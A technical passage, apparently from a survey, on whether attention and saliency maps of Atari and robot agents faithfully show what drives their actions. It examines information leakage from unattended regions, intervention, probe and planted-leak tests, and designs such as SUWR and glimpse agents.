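Both effects are proportional to the attention weight $A_j$. Slightly blurring a dark cell therefore has little effect, even if a larger change there would capture the head's attention. In the earlier four-cell example, cell 4 would have been dark in both an attention map and a blur map before the new enemy appeared there.

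Blurring also can't show that an agent relies on an object being absent. Mott and colleagues raise this objection to saliency maps, but it applies equally to their own check.

Saliency maps can also miss signals spread over many places. Suppose blurring 100 spots together would change a policy output by $d$, with each spot contributing equally. Blurring one spot then changes the output by $d/100$. The saliency formula squares the change, so each spot gets only 1/10,000 of the saliency that a single spot with the full effect would get. A policy that counts bricks could therefore produce a map with no visible saliency on the wall.

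Changing many places at once gives a better chance of finding such a signal. RISE, one of the methods compared in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), does this with randomly generated masks. But masks only hide what is in the frame, so they can't show how the agent would react to an object that isn't there.

### Replacing content and freezing weights

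A more informative test would replace the unattended content and control the attention weights separately. The version below is based on the definitions of leakage, not on a published experiment.

The test replaces the content of the unattended regions in a frame from a recorded game, then runs S3TA's vision core on the original and altered frames and saves the values and attention weights from each. It then computes the answer four times, once for each pairing of values and weights from the two frames. Pairing the altered values with the original weights is equivalent to freezing the attention, while taking both from the altered frame lets the agent recompute it. Pairing the original values with the altered weights isolates the effect of the change in attention weights.

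The table applies this to three imaginary policies. Each entry gives the answer channel that the policy uses and the resulting action.

| What the policy uses | Original values, original weights | Altered values, original weights | Original values, altered weights | Altered values, altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bricks in dark cells | 0.05, left | 0, right | 0.05, left | 0, right |
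| Position of the attended enemy | 0.98, right | 0.98, right | −0.63, left | −0.63, left |
| Whether the attended enemy is dangerous | 0, stay | 0.007, stay | 0, stay | 0.95, flee |

In the first row, a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the ball and spreads the other 0.1 over the dark cells, half of which contain bricks. Removing the bricks from the frame doesn't change the head's attention weights. The action changes even when those weights are frozen, so information about the bricks reaches the decision through the values.

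The second row uses the four-cell example. The new enemy in cell 4 draws attention away from the one in cell 1, which changes the position channel. The action changes when only the attention weights change, so information about the new enemy reaches the decision through the selection of cells.

In the third row, the action changes only when the values and weights change together. Attention shifts to the new enemy, and the policy then responds to what the enemy is.

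All three policies act differently on the two complete frames. The fish experiment compared only complete frames, so it couldn't have distinguished them.

If the action still changes with the weights frozen, the researcher can separate two kinds of leakage through values by using the altered values only at the bright cells and the original values elsewhere. If the action still changes, the vision network has mixed hidden content into the bright cells, which violates premise 2. If it changes only when the dark cells have the altered values, the leakage comes through small attention weights, which violates premise 1. The cut-off test on S3TA checked only for leakage through small weights.

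In AttentionAgent, changing the unselected patches while holding the selected positions fixed cannot change the action, because the controller receives only those positions from the frame. A more useful test is to replace the unselected patches, recompute the ranking, and record whether the selected positions change and whether the action changes with them. A researcher could run this test on the red markings in Pinto's version of CarRacing.

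If 300 random replacements of the unattended regions all leave the action unchanged, the true rate of changes is probably below 1%. That is reassuring about typical frames, but it doesn't prove that the action is independent of those regions, because the test could easily have missed an enemy that appears in one frame out of a thousand.

### Restoring or replaying memory

All four computations must start from the same memory. S3TA updates both its ConvLSTM and its policy LSTM at every step, so without a reset, each run would affect the next. The researcher has to save both states before processing the frame and restore them before each run. The previous action and reward must also be the same in all four.

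Restoring the states isolates the effect of the current frame, but it also preserves the agent's memory of earlier frames. For example, if the researcher erases the wall from one frame of Breakout, the ConvLSTM's state may still encode the wall.

Testing for this requires replaying a longer part of the game with the wall altered in every frame. The agent must receive the recorded actions and rewards, even if it would now act differently, or the two games will diverge. The frozen version uses the recorded attention weights at every step. If the final action differs, hidden content from some earlier frame affected it. Altering one earlier frame at a time can then show which one.

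S3TA computes its queries from its previous state, so in a test on a single frame they are identical in all four runs. In a longer replay, leaked information can change the state and therefore the later queries, which go to the policy as inputs even when the attention weights are frozen. Replaying the recorded queries as well would block this path, but the LSTM's state could still carry leaked information.

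### Unnatural frames

All these tests must replace the hidden content with something. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that the usual replacements, such as blurs and grey patches, produce images that the game could never have generated. The network's response to such an image may reveal little about how it plays.

They distinguish three kinds of intervention. A distortion changes pixels but not the game's state or any concept a person would recognize. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game's state but keeps the concept under study, for example by mirroring the screen. A "fat-hand" intervention accidentally changes other relevant things too, as when a researcher moves the player. The fish in Seaquest fits none of these exactly, because it adds a recognizable enemy to the image but not to the game.

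Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that draws each frame from a game state researchers can edit. They applied three kinds of saliency map to agents without an attention bottleneck or recurrent memory. In Breakout, the maps were bright at a tunnel through the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when they moved the wall sideways, the bright spot did not reliably move with the tunnel. It became weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right, so the brightness depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence.

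Their test in Amidar, a maze game, bears more directly on what a saliency map leaves out. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. They changed the score in four ways, such as holding it constant or replacing it with random numbers, and ran 50 samples of each. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the change. But the saliency on the score stayed close to its original pattern. Changes in saliency and reward were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27), so the agent can behave quite differently even when its saliency maps are similar.

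Part of the loss may come from the unnatural scores, since a real score never jumps at random or counts down from 3,000. Editing the game's state may still produce an unnatural frame, and it can change the attended content, for instance if removing an enemy also removes a bullet it would have fired. In a test of S3TA, the best replacement would probably be hidden content from another recorded frame with similar attended content, although close matches may be rare.

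A test on an unnatural frame can still refute the strict claim that changing the dark regions never affects the action, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary play. Atrey and colleagues also caution that their method would not work well for repeated interventions on recurrent agents, because these agents can memorize.

A survey of reinforcement learning papers found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Only 3 had further experimental support, and none of the 9 claims based on attention maps did. The survey recommends using such maps to find hypotheses and then testing them by experiment.

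### Attention profiles and behaviour

Beylier and colleagues respond to this criticism by combining saliency maps with behavioural tests. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and passes each unit's relevance back to the units that contributed to it, until it reaches the pixels. They then add up the relevance within each object, such as the ball or the wall, and track the totals during training. The "attention trajectories" in their paper's title refer to these totals, not to the weights of an attention module.

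The researchers trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms on Breakout. By the end of training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, while the A2C and PPO agents had about 20%. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, but the A2C and PPO agents kept theirs. Changing the score display and a wall, which had little relevance, had no measurable effect on any group.

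The comparison with the score display and wall is particularly useful because it tests features that the maps mark as unimportant. But it measured average reward over ten episodes, so some individual actions may have changed. It also changed only colour, so A2C and PPO agents may still have used the positions of the bricks, even though they coped with a new colour.

In a second experiment, agents chose between two balls in a custom version of Pong. Over 100 trials each, they mostly interacted with the ball that had more relevance, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. This connects the profiles to behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the highlighted pixels caused each choice.

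Beylier and colleagues ran some causal tests of particular features, but no general test of whether a policy uses a feature. They say profiles alone can't establish this, and they leave causal probing to future work. Their agents also had no attention bottleneck, so the results don't show whether unattended content can affect decisions despite one.

### Decoding hidden content

A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. A researcher could look for leakage in S3TA by recording its four answer vectors over many frames and training a probe to predict something in the dark regions, such as the oxygen gauge's level. Accurate predictions on new frames would show that the answers contain information about the gauge. The probe changes nothing in the agent, so it is not an intervention test.

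A probe that tests for leakage from unattended regions needs a baseline, because attended content can also predict hidden content. For example, a submarine rising towards the surface suggests that its oxygen is low. A second probe should therefore receive only the attended parts of the image, and the first probe is evidence of leakage only if it predicts hidden content better than the second. The attended parts should include the whole receptive field of each highly attended cell, or ordinary local features will look like a leak. The second probe also needs the earlier attended content, so that remembered information is not mistaken for leakage from the current image.

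*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* gives a good example of a probe with clear expected results. A simulated robot receives an early cue about where to grasp an object and where to place it, and must remember both. The probe used classifiers to predict these two facts from the robot's raw observations at each stage. Their accuracy was 99% to 100% when the observation was supposed to reveal the fact, and 46% to 53% otherwise, close to the 50% expected by chance.

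Information that a probe can decode may not affect the action. Suppose an answer has two channels, $x$ and $z$, and the policy's preference for moving left is $2x$. A probe can read $z$ perfectly, but changing $z$ never changes the action. The robot study provides a more realistic example. In one version of its policy, the memory held 0.56 bits about a starting position, although choosing where to place the object didn't require it.

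A successful probe therefore needs a follow-up intervention. The researcher could replace the component of the answer that encodes the gauge with its value from another frame and check whether the action changes. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the probe may be too simple to detect the encoding. If two channels have equal values when an enemy is present and opposite values when it is absent, a linear probe may detect nothing, even though the policy's next layers can easily compare the channels.

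For AttentionAgent, the probe would receive the twenty coordinates instead of an answer vector. In CarRacing with a noisy background, for example, it could be used to predict the lane's position. Accurate predictions would support Tang and Ha's suggestion that the controller infers the lane from where the patches lie, but they wouldn't show how the controller does so.

### An evaluator that can't learn the code

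Probes can find information in a selection, but they don't show whether the selected content alone would have been enough for the decision. Jethani and colleagues address this with EVAL-X, a test for classifiers that select a few features and predict a label from them. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on random selections of features, then gives that evaluator the features the selector chose.

Let $r$ be a random mask that keeps each feature with probability one half, and $m(x,r)$ the input with the other features hidden. The evaluator $q$ learns to maximize

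$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q\big(y \mid m(x,r)\big)\big]$$

where $y$ is the label. Since the masks don't depend on the input, the choice of features carries no information about the label during training. The evaluator can only learn what the visible values imply. If the selector later uses the position of a feature as a code, the evaluator has had no chance to learn it.

An older test called ROAR retrains a model on the selector's own masks. This avoids testing a model on unfamiliar masked images, but the new model can learn how the selector encodes the label in its masks, in which case the test misses the problem. EVAL-X avoids this flaw, and it detected the selector that encoded a digit in the choice of one pixel. On chest X-rays with two possible labels, the accuracy of three jointly trained methods fell from at least 73% to between 52% and 54% under EVAL-X, which is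 close to guessing.

Smaller drops are harder to interpret. REAL-X, a method by the same researchers, trains its predictor on random masks so that the predictor can't learn a code. REAL-X's accuracy on digits still fell from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X. Omitting control flow features also produces modest drops. On one artificial dataset, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 66.8% for a method that often left out such a feature.

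The random masks also make training differ from testing. A mask over 784 pixels keeps about 392 of them, give or take 14, so the evaluator almost never trains on an image with only one visible pixel. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X performed similarly to separate models trained for each subset of features, but acknowledged that training the evaluator perfectly may be difficult.

A version of EVAL-X for AttentionAgent should therefore train its evaluator on random sets of ten patches, not on half of all 529. The evaluator could learn to predict the action of an expert that sees the full screen. If the evaluator were given the contents and positions of the patches AttentionAgent selected and still chose much worse actions than AttentionAgent's controller, the selection might be carrying extra information. The evaluator would need the same access to earlier frames as the controller,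 since otherwise the difference could come from memory. Even then, EVAL-X would test what the selected patches reveal about good actions, not whether changing a particular unattended region alters the agent's action.

### Planting a known leak

Researchers can check a leakage test by running it on an agent with a known leak. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes an early version of this idea. The researchers added "hint pixels" encoding an expert's most likely action to the top of each frame, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents received random hints. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the blur maps clearly showed which agents used the hints.

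This is good evidence that blur maps can find a strong signal in a small, known place, but not that they can find weak or widely spread signals. Testing that would require varying the strength of the planted leak.

A September 2026 audit in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* tried three rules for detecting leaks in a policy's observations. The policy was supposed to remember where to place an object while a simulated robot held it. The researchers leaked the answer by shifting the object's observed height slightly up or down depending on the correct place. The sensor already had 2 mm of noise. They varied the size of the shift and trained policies from 16 random seeds for each size.

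The task requires the policy's memory to hold 1 bit. Rule A flags a policy that places the object correctly while its memory holds less than 0.9 bits. Rule B flags a policy that places the object correctly but fails a broader test of whether its memory holds the required information throughout the task. Rule B′ checks only the period between grasping and placing, when the leak occurs.

| Height shift | 0 mm | 0.5 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm | 4 mm | 8 mm |
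|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 59% | 52% | 61% | 83% | 84% | 96% |
| Policies that placed correctly, out of 16 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Flagged by rule A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flagged by rule B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| Flagged by rule B′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 4 |

The leak improved performance, so it was not apparent from the scores. Rule A, the only rule fixed before the experiment, flagged 1 of the 96 policies. It failed because policies that used the leak often had other content in their memories. With a shift of 2 mm, their memories held between 1.0 and 2.7 bits, so they didn't look empty.

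The other two rules did better, but the researchers devised them after seeing the results. On separate recordings without a planted leak, rule B wrongly flagged 9 of 166 correct policies trained without extra supervision, and 51 of 627 correct policies overall. Rule B′ flagged none of the 166 and 18 of the 627, but it became less sensitive when the leak was largest. At 8 mm, a policy could copy the visible answer into its memory, so the memory appeared to hold the right information.

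The researchers call these figures "empirical alarm rates, not a leakage certificate". A policy that places objects correctly by their standard can still make a few errors, and those errors alone can make it fail the memory test even when there is no leak. They recommend probing the observations directly to check for a leak.

The robot policies had no attention module, so the alarm rates don't carry over to S3TA, but the method does. A researcher could plant a cue of adjustable strength in a region that S3TA doesn't attend to, train the agent with it, and run the blur, replacement and probe tests at each strength. The weakest cue that a test reliably detects would show how much leakage a negative result from that test can rule out, at least for cues of that kind.

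## Agent designs that restrict access, and what they cost

Tests can fail to detect that hidden content affects a decision, so some designers build models in which that content has no route to the decision. Most of these designs block only one route. The table lists the premise that each design secures.

| Design | Secures | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights that can be exactly zero | Premise 1 | Mixed features, memory, the choice of cells |
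| Encoder with small receptive fields | Premise 2 | Small weights, memory in the policy, the choice of cells |
| No skip paths and no reward input | Premise 3, within one time step | Small weights, mixed features, the choice of cells |
| Controller trained on random selections | Part of premise 4 | Selections that favour one answer |
| Each position chosen only from content already seen | All four, for a still image | In a game, content from older frames |
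| A cost on information | None of them | Any region, up to the limit |

### Exact zeros and local cells

Sparsemax, the replacement for softmax mentioned earlier, subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$A_j = \max(\ell_j - \tau,\; 0)$$

It sets the threshold $\tau$ so that the weights add up to one. In the earlier row of four cells, with scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0, $\tau$ is 4, so the first cell gets a weight of 1 and the others get exactly 0. The values in the other three cells contribute nothing to the answer, so premise 1 holds. The score of cell 4 can rise from 0 to 4 without changing any weight, whereas under softmax any rise changes the weights.

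Sparsemax doesn't guarantee premise 4, though. If an enemy raises the score of cell 4 to 8, the threshold becomes 7, and cell 4 takes all the attention from cell 1. Exact zeros also make training harder, because a cell with zero weight receives no gradient through the attention module.

Small receptive fields make premise 2 true, and Pham and Cangelosi's non-overlapping convolutions achieved this while lowering the score only slightly. S3TA would need a further change, because its ConvLSTM spreads content by one cell per step. If the ConvLSTM's filter covered one cell instead of a 3 by 3 block, a cell's receptive field would stay 20 pixels wide in every frame, however old. In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) use this kind of memory in a model that views an image through a series of glimpses. Each location has its own LSTM memory, although the encoder still mixes features within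 a glimpse before they reach the memory. Hassler and colleagues suspect that updating each location separately is one reason their model scores below a similar network that processes the whole image.

### Sequential unmasking

Oosterhuis and colleagues designed a selector that meets their own condition for no leakage. They call it SUWR, for sequential unmasking without reversion. It handles one input as follows:

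1. It starts with every feature hidden.
2. It computes a probability of stopping from the visible values alone. If it stops, the predictor answers from those values.
3. Otherwise, it uses the visible values to choose one or more hidden features and reveals them.
4. It returns to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds, and never hides a feature again.

The proof that SUWR has no leakage follows the selection round by round. Let $q_t(S \mid x)$ be the probability that the visible set is $S$ after $t$ rounds on input $x$. To reach $S$, the selector must have had some smaller set $R$ visible, decided not to stop, and added the missing features:

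$$q_t(S \mid x) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} q_{t-1}(R \mid x)\,\big(1-\text{stop}(x_R)\big)\,\text{add}(S \setminus R \mid x_R)$$

At the start nothing is visible, so the probabilities are the same for every input. Each later factor depends only on values in $R$, which is part of $S$. The probability of ending with $S$ therefore depends only on the values in $S$, which is the condition for no leakage.

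SUWR needs the rule against hiding a feature once it has been revealed. Without that rule, a selector in the chest pain example could reveal the troponin level, use it to choose between heart imaging and an X-ray, and then hide it. The final selection would then depend on a value that it didn't show.

The guarantee also holds under intervention. If the random draws stay fixed and someone replaces the hidden features with any other values, even ones that never occur in the data, the selection and the answer don't change. This is because every step still receives the same visible values.

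SUWR's selections can also show that a decision depended on something being absent. In one example, SUWR had narrowed a handwritten digit down to a 3 or an 8, then revealed a blank patch and settled on 3. When the researchers filled the patch with grey, the answer changed to 8, so the decision had depended on the patch being blank. Similarly, in the imaginary ball game, an agent built like SUWR could learn that the corner was empty only by revealing it.

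Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free selector when all combinations of values are possible. When some combinations are impossible, SUWR can't reproduce some leak-free selectors. For example, if exactly one of two cells holds a ball, a selector that always picks that cell is leak-free, but SUWR can't reproduce it because its first pick can't depend on what either cell contains.

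### Accuracy and sparsity

Their first experiment used ten binary features in five pairs. The label was the square of the number of pairs in which both features were 1. A selector can determine the label without leakage by checking one feature per pair, then checking the other only if the first is 1. This takes 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 features on average. TabNet, an existing method, predicted every label correctly from only two features.

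The researchers also calculated the best possible trade-off between error and number of features without leakage. All four existing methods they tested, including L2X, REAL-X and TabNet, did better than this limit, which proves that they leak. SUWR stayed close to the limit and never crossed it. TabNet selects features with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero, so the result also shows that exact zeros don't prevent selection leakage.

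A second experiment tested the methods on new data, in which the labels depended on a few of eleven features. A control flow feature determined which ones. The table shows the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Dataset | All features | Best existing method | SUWR | Only the relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.558 | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.818 |
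| 5 | 0.662 | 0.791 | 0.816 | 0.823 |
| 6 | 0.692 | 0.877 | 0.896 | 0.902 |

SUWR selected the control flow feature every time. It learned to select that feature first, which is sensible because it makes its first selection before seeing any features. It was less sparse than some other methods. On dataset 4, 20% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 10% for one leaking method.

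On images of clothing, SUWR did better with six nine-pixel patches than a fixed-selection method did with ten. It classified one bag from three patches on the bag's edges and an empty patch above it. On handwritten digits, SUWR's advantage over the fixed-selection method almost disappeared beyond thirty pixels.

In these experiments, restricting access did little harm to predictions and often improved them. This may not hold for games, because most of the eleven features in the second experiment were noise, so ignoring the noise helped, whereas an important event in a game can happen almost anywhere on the screen. SUWR also runs its selector once per round, so an agent that revealed ten patches one at a time would need ten runs per frame, while AttentionAgent ranks all its patches in one run.

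### Glimpse agents

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, had built an agent with nearly the same form ten years earlier. At each step it extracts a small "glimpse" from the image $x_t$ at a location $l_{t-1}$ that it has already chosen, then updates its memory $h_t$:

$$g_t = f_g(x_t,\, l_{t-1}), \qquad h_t = f_h(h_{t-1},\, g_t)$$

The agent then draws its action and next location from probabilities that depend only on $h_t$. Its next location therefore depends only on earlier glimpses, as in SUWR, and it can't undo a glimpse. It may forget what it saw, but forgetting adds no information about places it never looked at.

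In the simplest experiment, the agent classified handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Each glimpse was one sharp patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and the first location was random. The error rate was 42.85% with one glimpse, 6.27% with two and 1.29% with six, compared with 1.35% for a network that received the whole image. Six glimpses cover at most 384 of the 784 pixels, so the agent did about as well as that network even though at least half the image had no influence on its answer.

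For larger images, the agent also receives a coarse view of the surroundings, so its decision can depend on more than the sharp patch. In the paper's game, Catch, a one-pixel ball falls down a 24 by 24 screen and the agent moves a paddle to catch it. Each glimpse contains patches 6, 12 and 24 pixels wide, with the larger two shrunk to 6 by 6. When the agent looks at the middle of the screen, the widest patch covers the whole screen. In that case, the paper's statement that the agent "never senses the environment in full" is true only of fine detail. The agent can roughly locate the ball anywhere on the screen, which a map of only the sharp patch would not show.

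The reward is less of a problem. Mnih and colleagues write that they trained the agent "using only the final reward as input", but in their equations the glimpse is the network's only input. The phrase probably refers to the training signal. If so, the reward is not an extra input that can affect the agent's decisions, as it is in S3TA.

A changing scene weakens the guarantee in another way. In Catch, every glimpse comes from a new frame, and the agent chooses where to look before that frame appears, so the choice can't reveal anything about the frame. This supports premise 4. But the agent also acts on remembered glimpses of places that may have changed since. The guarantee therefore supports only the cumulative claim that the decision depends on content the agent has looked at, whether now or earlier.

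After 20 million frames of training, the best agent caught the ball about 85% of the time, mostly by tracking it near the bottom of the screen. Mnih and colleagues give no score for an agent with a full view, so we don't know whether, or how much, the restriction hurt performance in this game.

### What a narrow view costs in Atari

*Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (Shang and Ryoo, 2023) compares agents with partial and full views of the screen on 26 Atari games. The partial-view agent chooses a joystick move and one of 16 positions for a square crop of the 84 by 84 pixel screen. A simple memory pastes the last three crops together. Scores are relative to a DQN agent that sees the whole screen and trains on the same amount of data, so a score of 1 means equal performance.

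The agent scored 0.805 when it saw only a crop of 50 by 50 pixels, which is 35% of the screen. When the researchers added a blurred 20 by 20 view of the surroundings, the agent beat the full-view agent by 0.01 to 0.2, depending on crop size. With the largest crop, it outscored the full-view agent in 13 of the 26 games.

The blurred surroundings recover the lost score, but they also give the agent access to the whole screen again. For example, the agent could use them to estimate how many bricks remain in Breakout. The only remaining guarantee is that a change outside the crop can't affect the decision if it leaves the blurred image the same. An accurate map for this agent would show the blurred frame with the sharp crop on top, because that is what the agent receives.

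Without the blurred surroundings, the agent can miss events. A crop of 20 by 20 pixels covers 6% of the screen, and three of them cover at most 17%. An enemy that appears elsewhere can't affect the action until the agent looks there. No training method can change this without also removing the guarantee that the action depends only on what the agent has looked at.

Glimpse agents are also harder to train. Shang and Ryoo reward their agent for choosing views from which a separate network can infer its latest move. Removing this reward lowered the score with the largest crop from 0.805 to 0.421, and removing the memory as well lowered it to 0.231. An agent with the memory but randomly chosen views scored 0.367. After training on five times as much data, the full-view agent scored 4.106, and the glimpse agents were still learning more slowly.

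### Glimpse models in 2025 and 2026

*CR-Eyes* (2026) adapts Shang and Ryoo's design to imitate human players. Its Atari agent chooses among 25 gaze positions, and larger eye movements take longer. The agent sees only the last four patches, so four maps can show everything it received from the screen.

Most other recent work uses still images. One version of the classifier in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) receives only a sharp crop at each of 12 steps, so it closely resembles the 2014 digit model.

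How much a restricted view reduces performance depends on the task. FoAViS takes four glimpses of an image, each sharp in the centre and increasingly coarse towards the edges. Together they sample as many pixels as the full-image network that Hassler and colleagues compare it with. FoAViS correctly classified 68.5% of ImageNet photographs, against 70.5% for the full-image network. The gap was larger when the networks had to label every pixel of a scene, where FoAViS scored 24.3 and the full-image network 30.7 on a measure of overlap with the correct regions. Performance falls more on tasks that require information from the whole image, and many games probably require this too. Every FoAViS glimpse still reaches across the image, so no region goes completely unseen.

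Results for robots are mixed. *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) reduced the computation for vision by 94% by concentrating image patches around a predicted gaze point, and reports that performance did not drop and may have improved. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), blurring the image away from the gaze point lowered the success rate from 85.9% to 78.5%. The suggested reason is that the robot lost useful context, such as the shape of the table.

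Some models described in terms of gaze don't restrict access. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) computes features from the full image, then rescales them around a gaze point. Its maps have the same weaknesses as the other gated maps discussed earlier.

### Paying for information

Another approach is to add noise to what the policy receives and charge the agent for the information that gets through. Training then maximizes

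$$\text{return} - \beta \times \text{information}$$

where $\beta$ is the price per bit. If a number has variance $s$ and the added noise is Gaussian with variance $n$, the result carries at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1+s/n)$ bits. A signal with three times the variance of the noise can carry 1 bit.

A penalty on information limits how much information passes, but not which region it comes from. An agent limited to 1 bit could use it to encode whether there is an enemy in a dark corner. The penalty also usually applies to the average amount of information, so information about a rare but deadly enemy would add very little to the penalty. Adding fixed noise to a bounded signal would set a firm limit on the amount, but would still not restrict which region the information comes from.

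InfoBot, an agent from 2019, is penalized for the information that its actions reveal about its goal, given its current state. The penalty doesn't concern regions of the screen. The variational bandwidth bottleneck, from 2020, is closer to SUWR. It divides the input into an ordinary part and a restricted part, and uses only the ordinary part to decide whether to access the restricted part, so that decision can't reveal what the restricted part contains. Applying this method to a screen would require dividing the screen into regions in advance. An agent that decided whether to access several regions, one after another, would be very similar to SUWR.

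### Full access with good tests

One can argue that instead of restricting the selector's access, it is better to let it process everything and then test for leaks. Jethani and colleagues take this approach with EVAL-X and with REAL-X, whose selector has full access and whose predictor trains on random selections. On their three artificial datasets, REAL-X selected the control flow feature every time. Two radiologists also ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the parts each method selected were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other methods' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

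But REAL-X was one of the methods that beat the leak-free limit. A selector can leak information without a code. Suppose three coins are tossed, the label is the majority side, and the selector may reveal one coin. A predictor trained on randomly chosen coins learns that a visible head means a 75% chance of a majority of heads. A selector that sees all three coins can always reveal one from the majority, so information from the hidden coins raises the predictor's accuracy from 75% to 100%.

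EVAL-X wouldn't detect this from accuracy alone, because its evaluator, trained in the same way, would also be right every time. A better warning sign would be the gap between the evaluator's 100% accuracy and its 75% confidence.

Training on random selections also reduces performance, and FoAViS gives a rough measure of how much. Hassler and colleagues trained one version on random glimpses and then gave it the locations chosen by a trained policy. It classified 66.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 68.5% for the version trained together with the policy. AttentionAgent would need a larger change to be trained this way, because random coordinates carry no information about the screen and its controller would also have to receive the contents of the patches.

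For an agent that has to react to events anywhere on the screen, full access with good tests is probably still the better choice. A strict glimpse agent can miss an enemy entirely, while a full-access agent may react correctly but not show why on its attention map. The choice is different if someone needs a guarantee that unseen content had no effect, because tests cannot provide one. If the concern is a single known region, such as the score display, blanking it out before any part of the agent processes the frame is much simpler than either approach.
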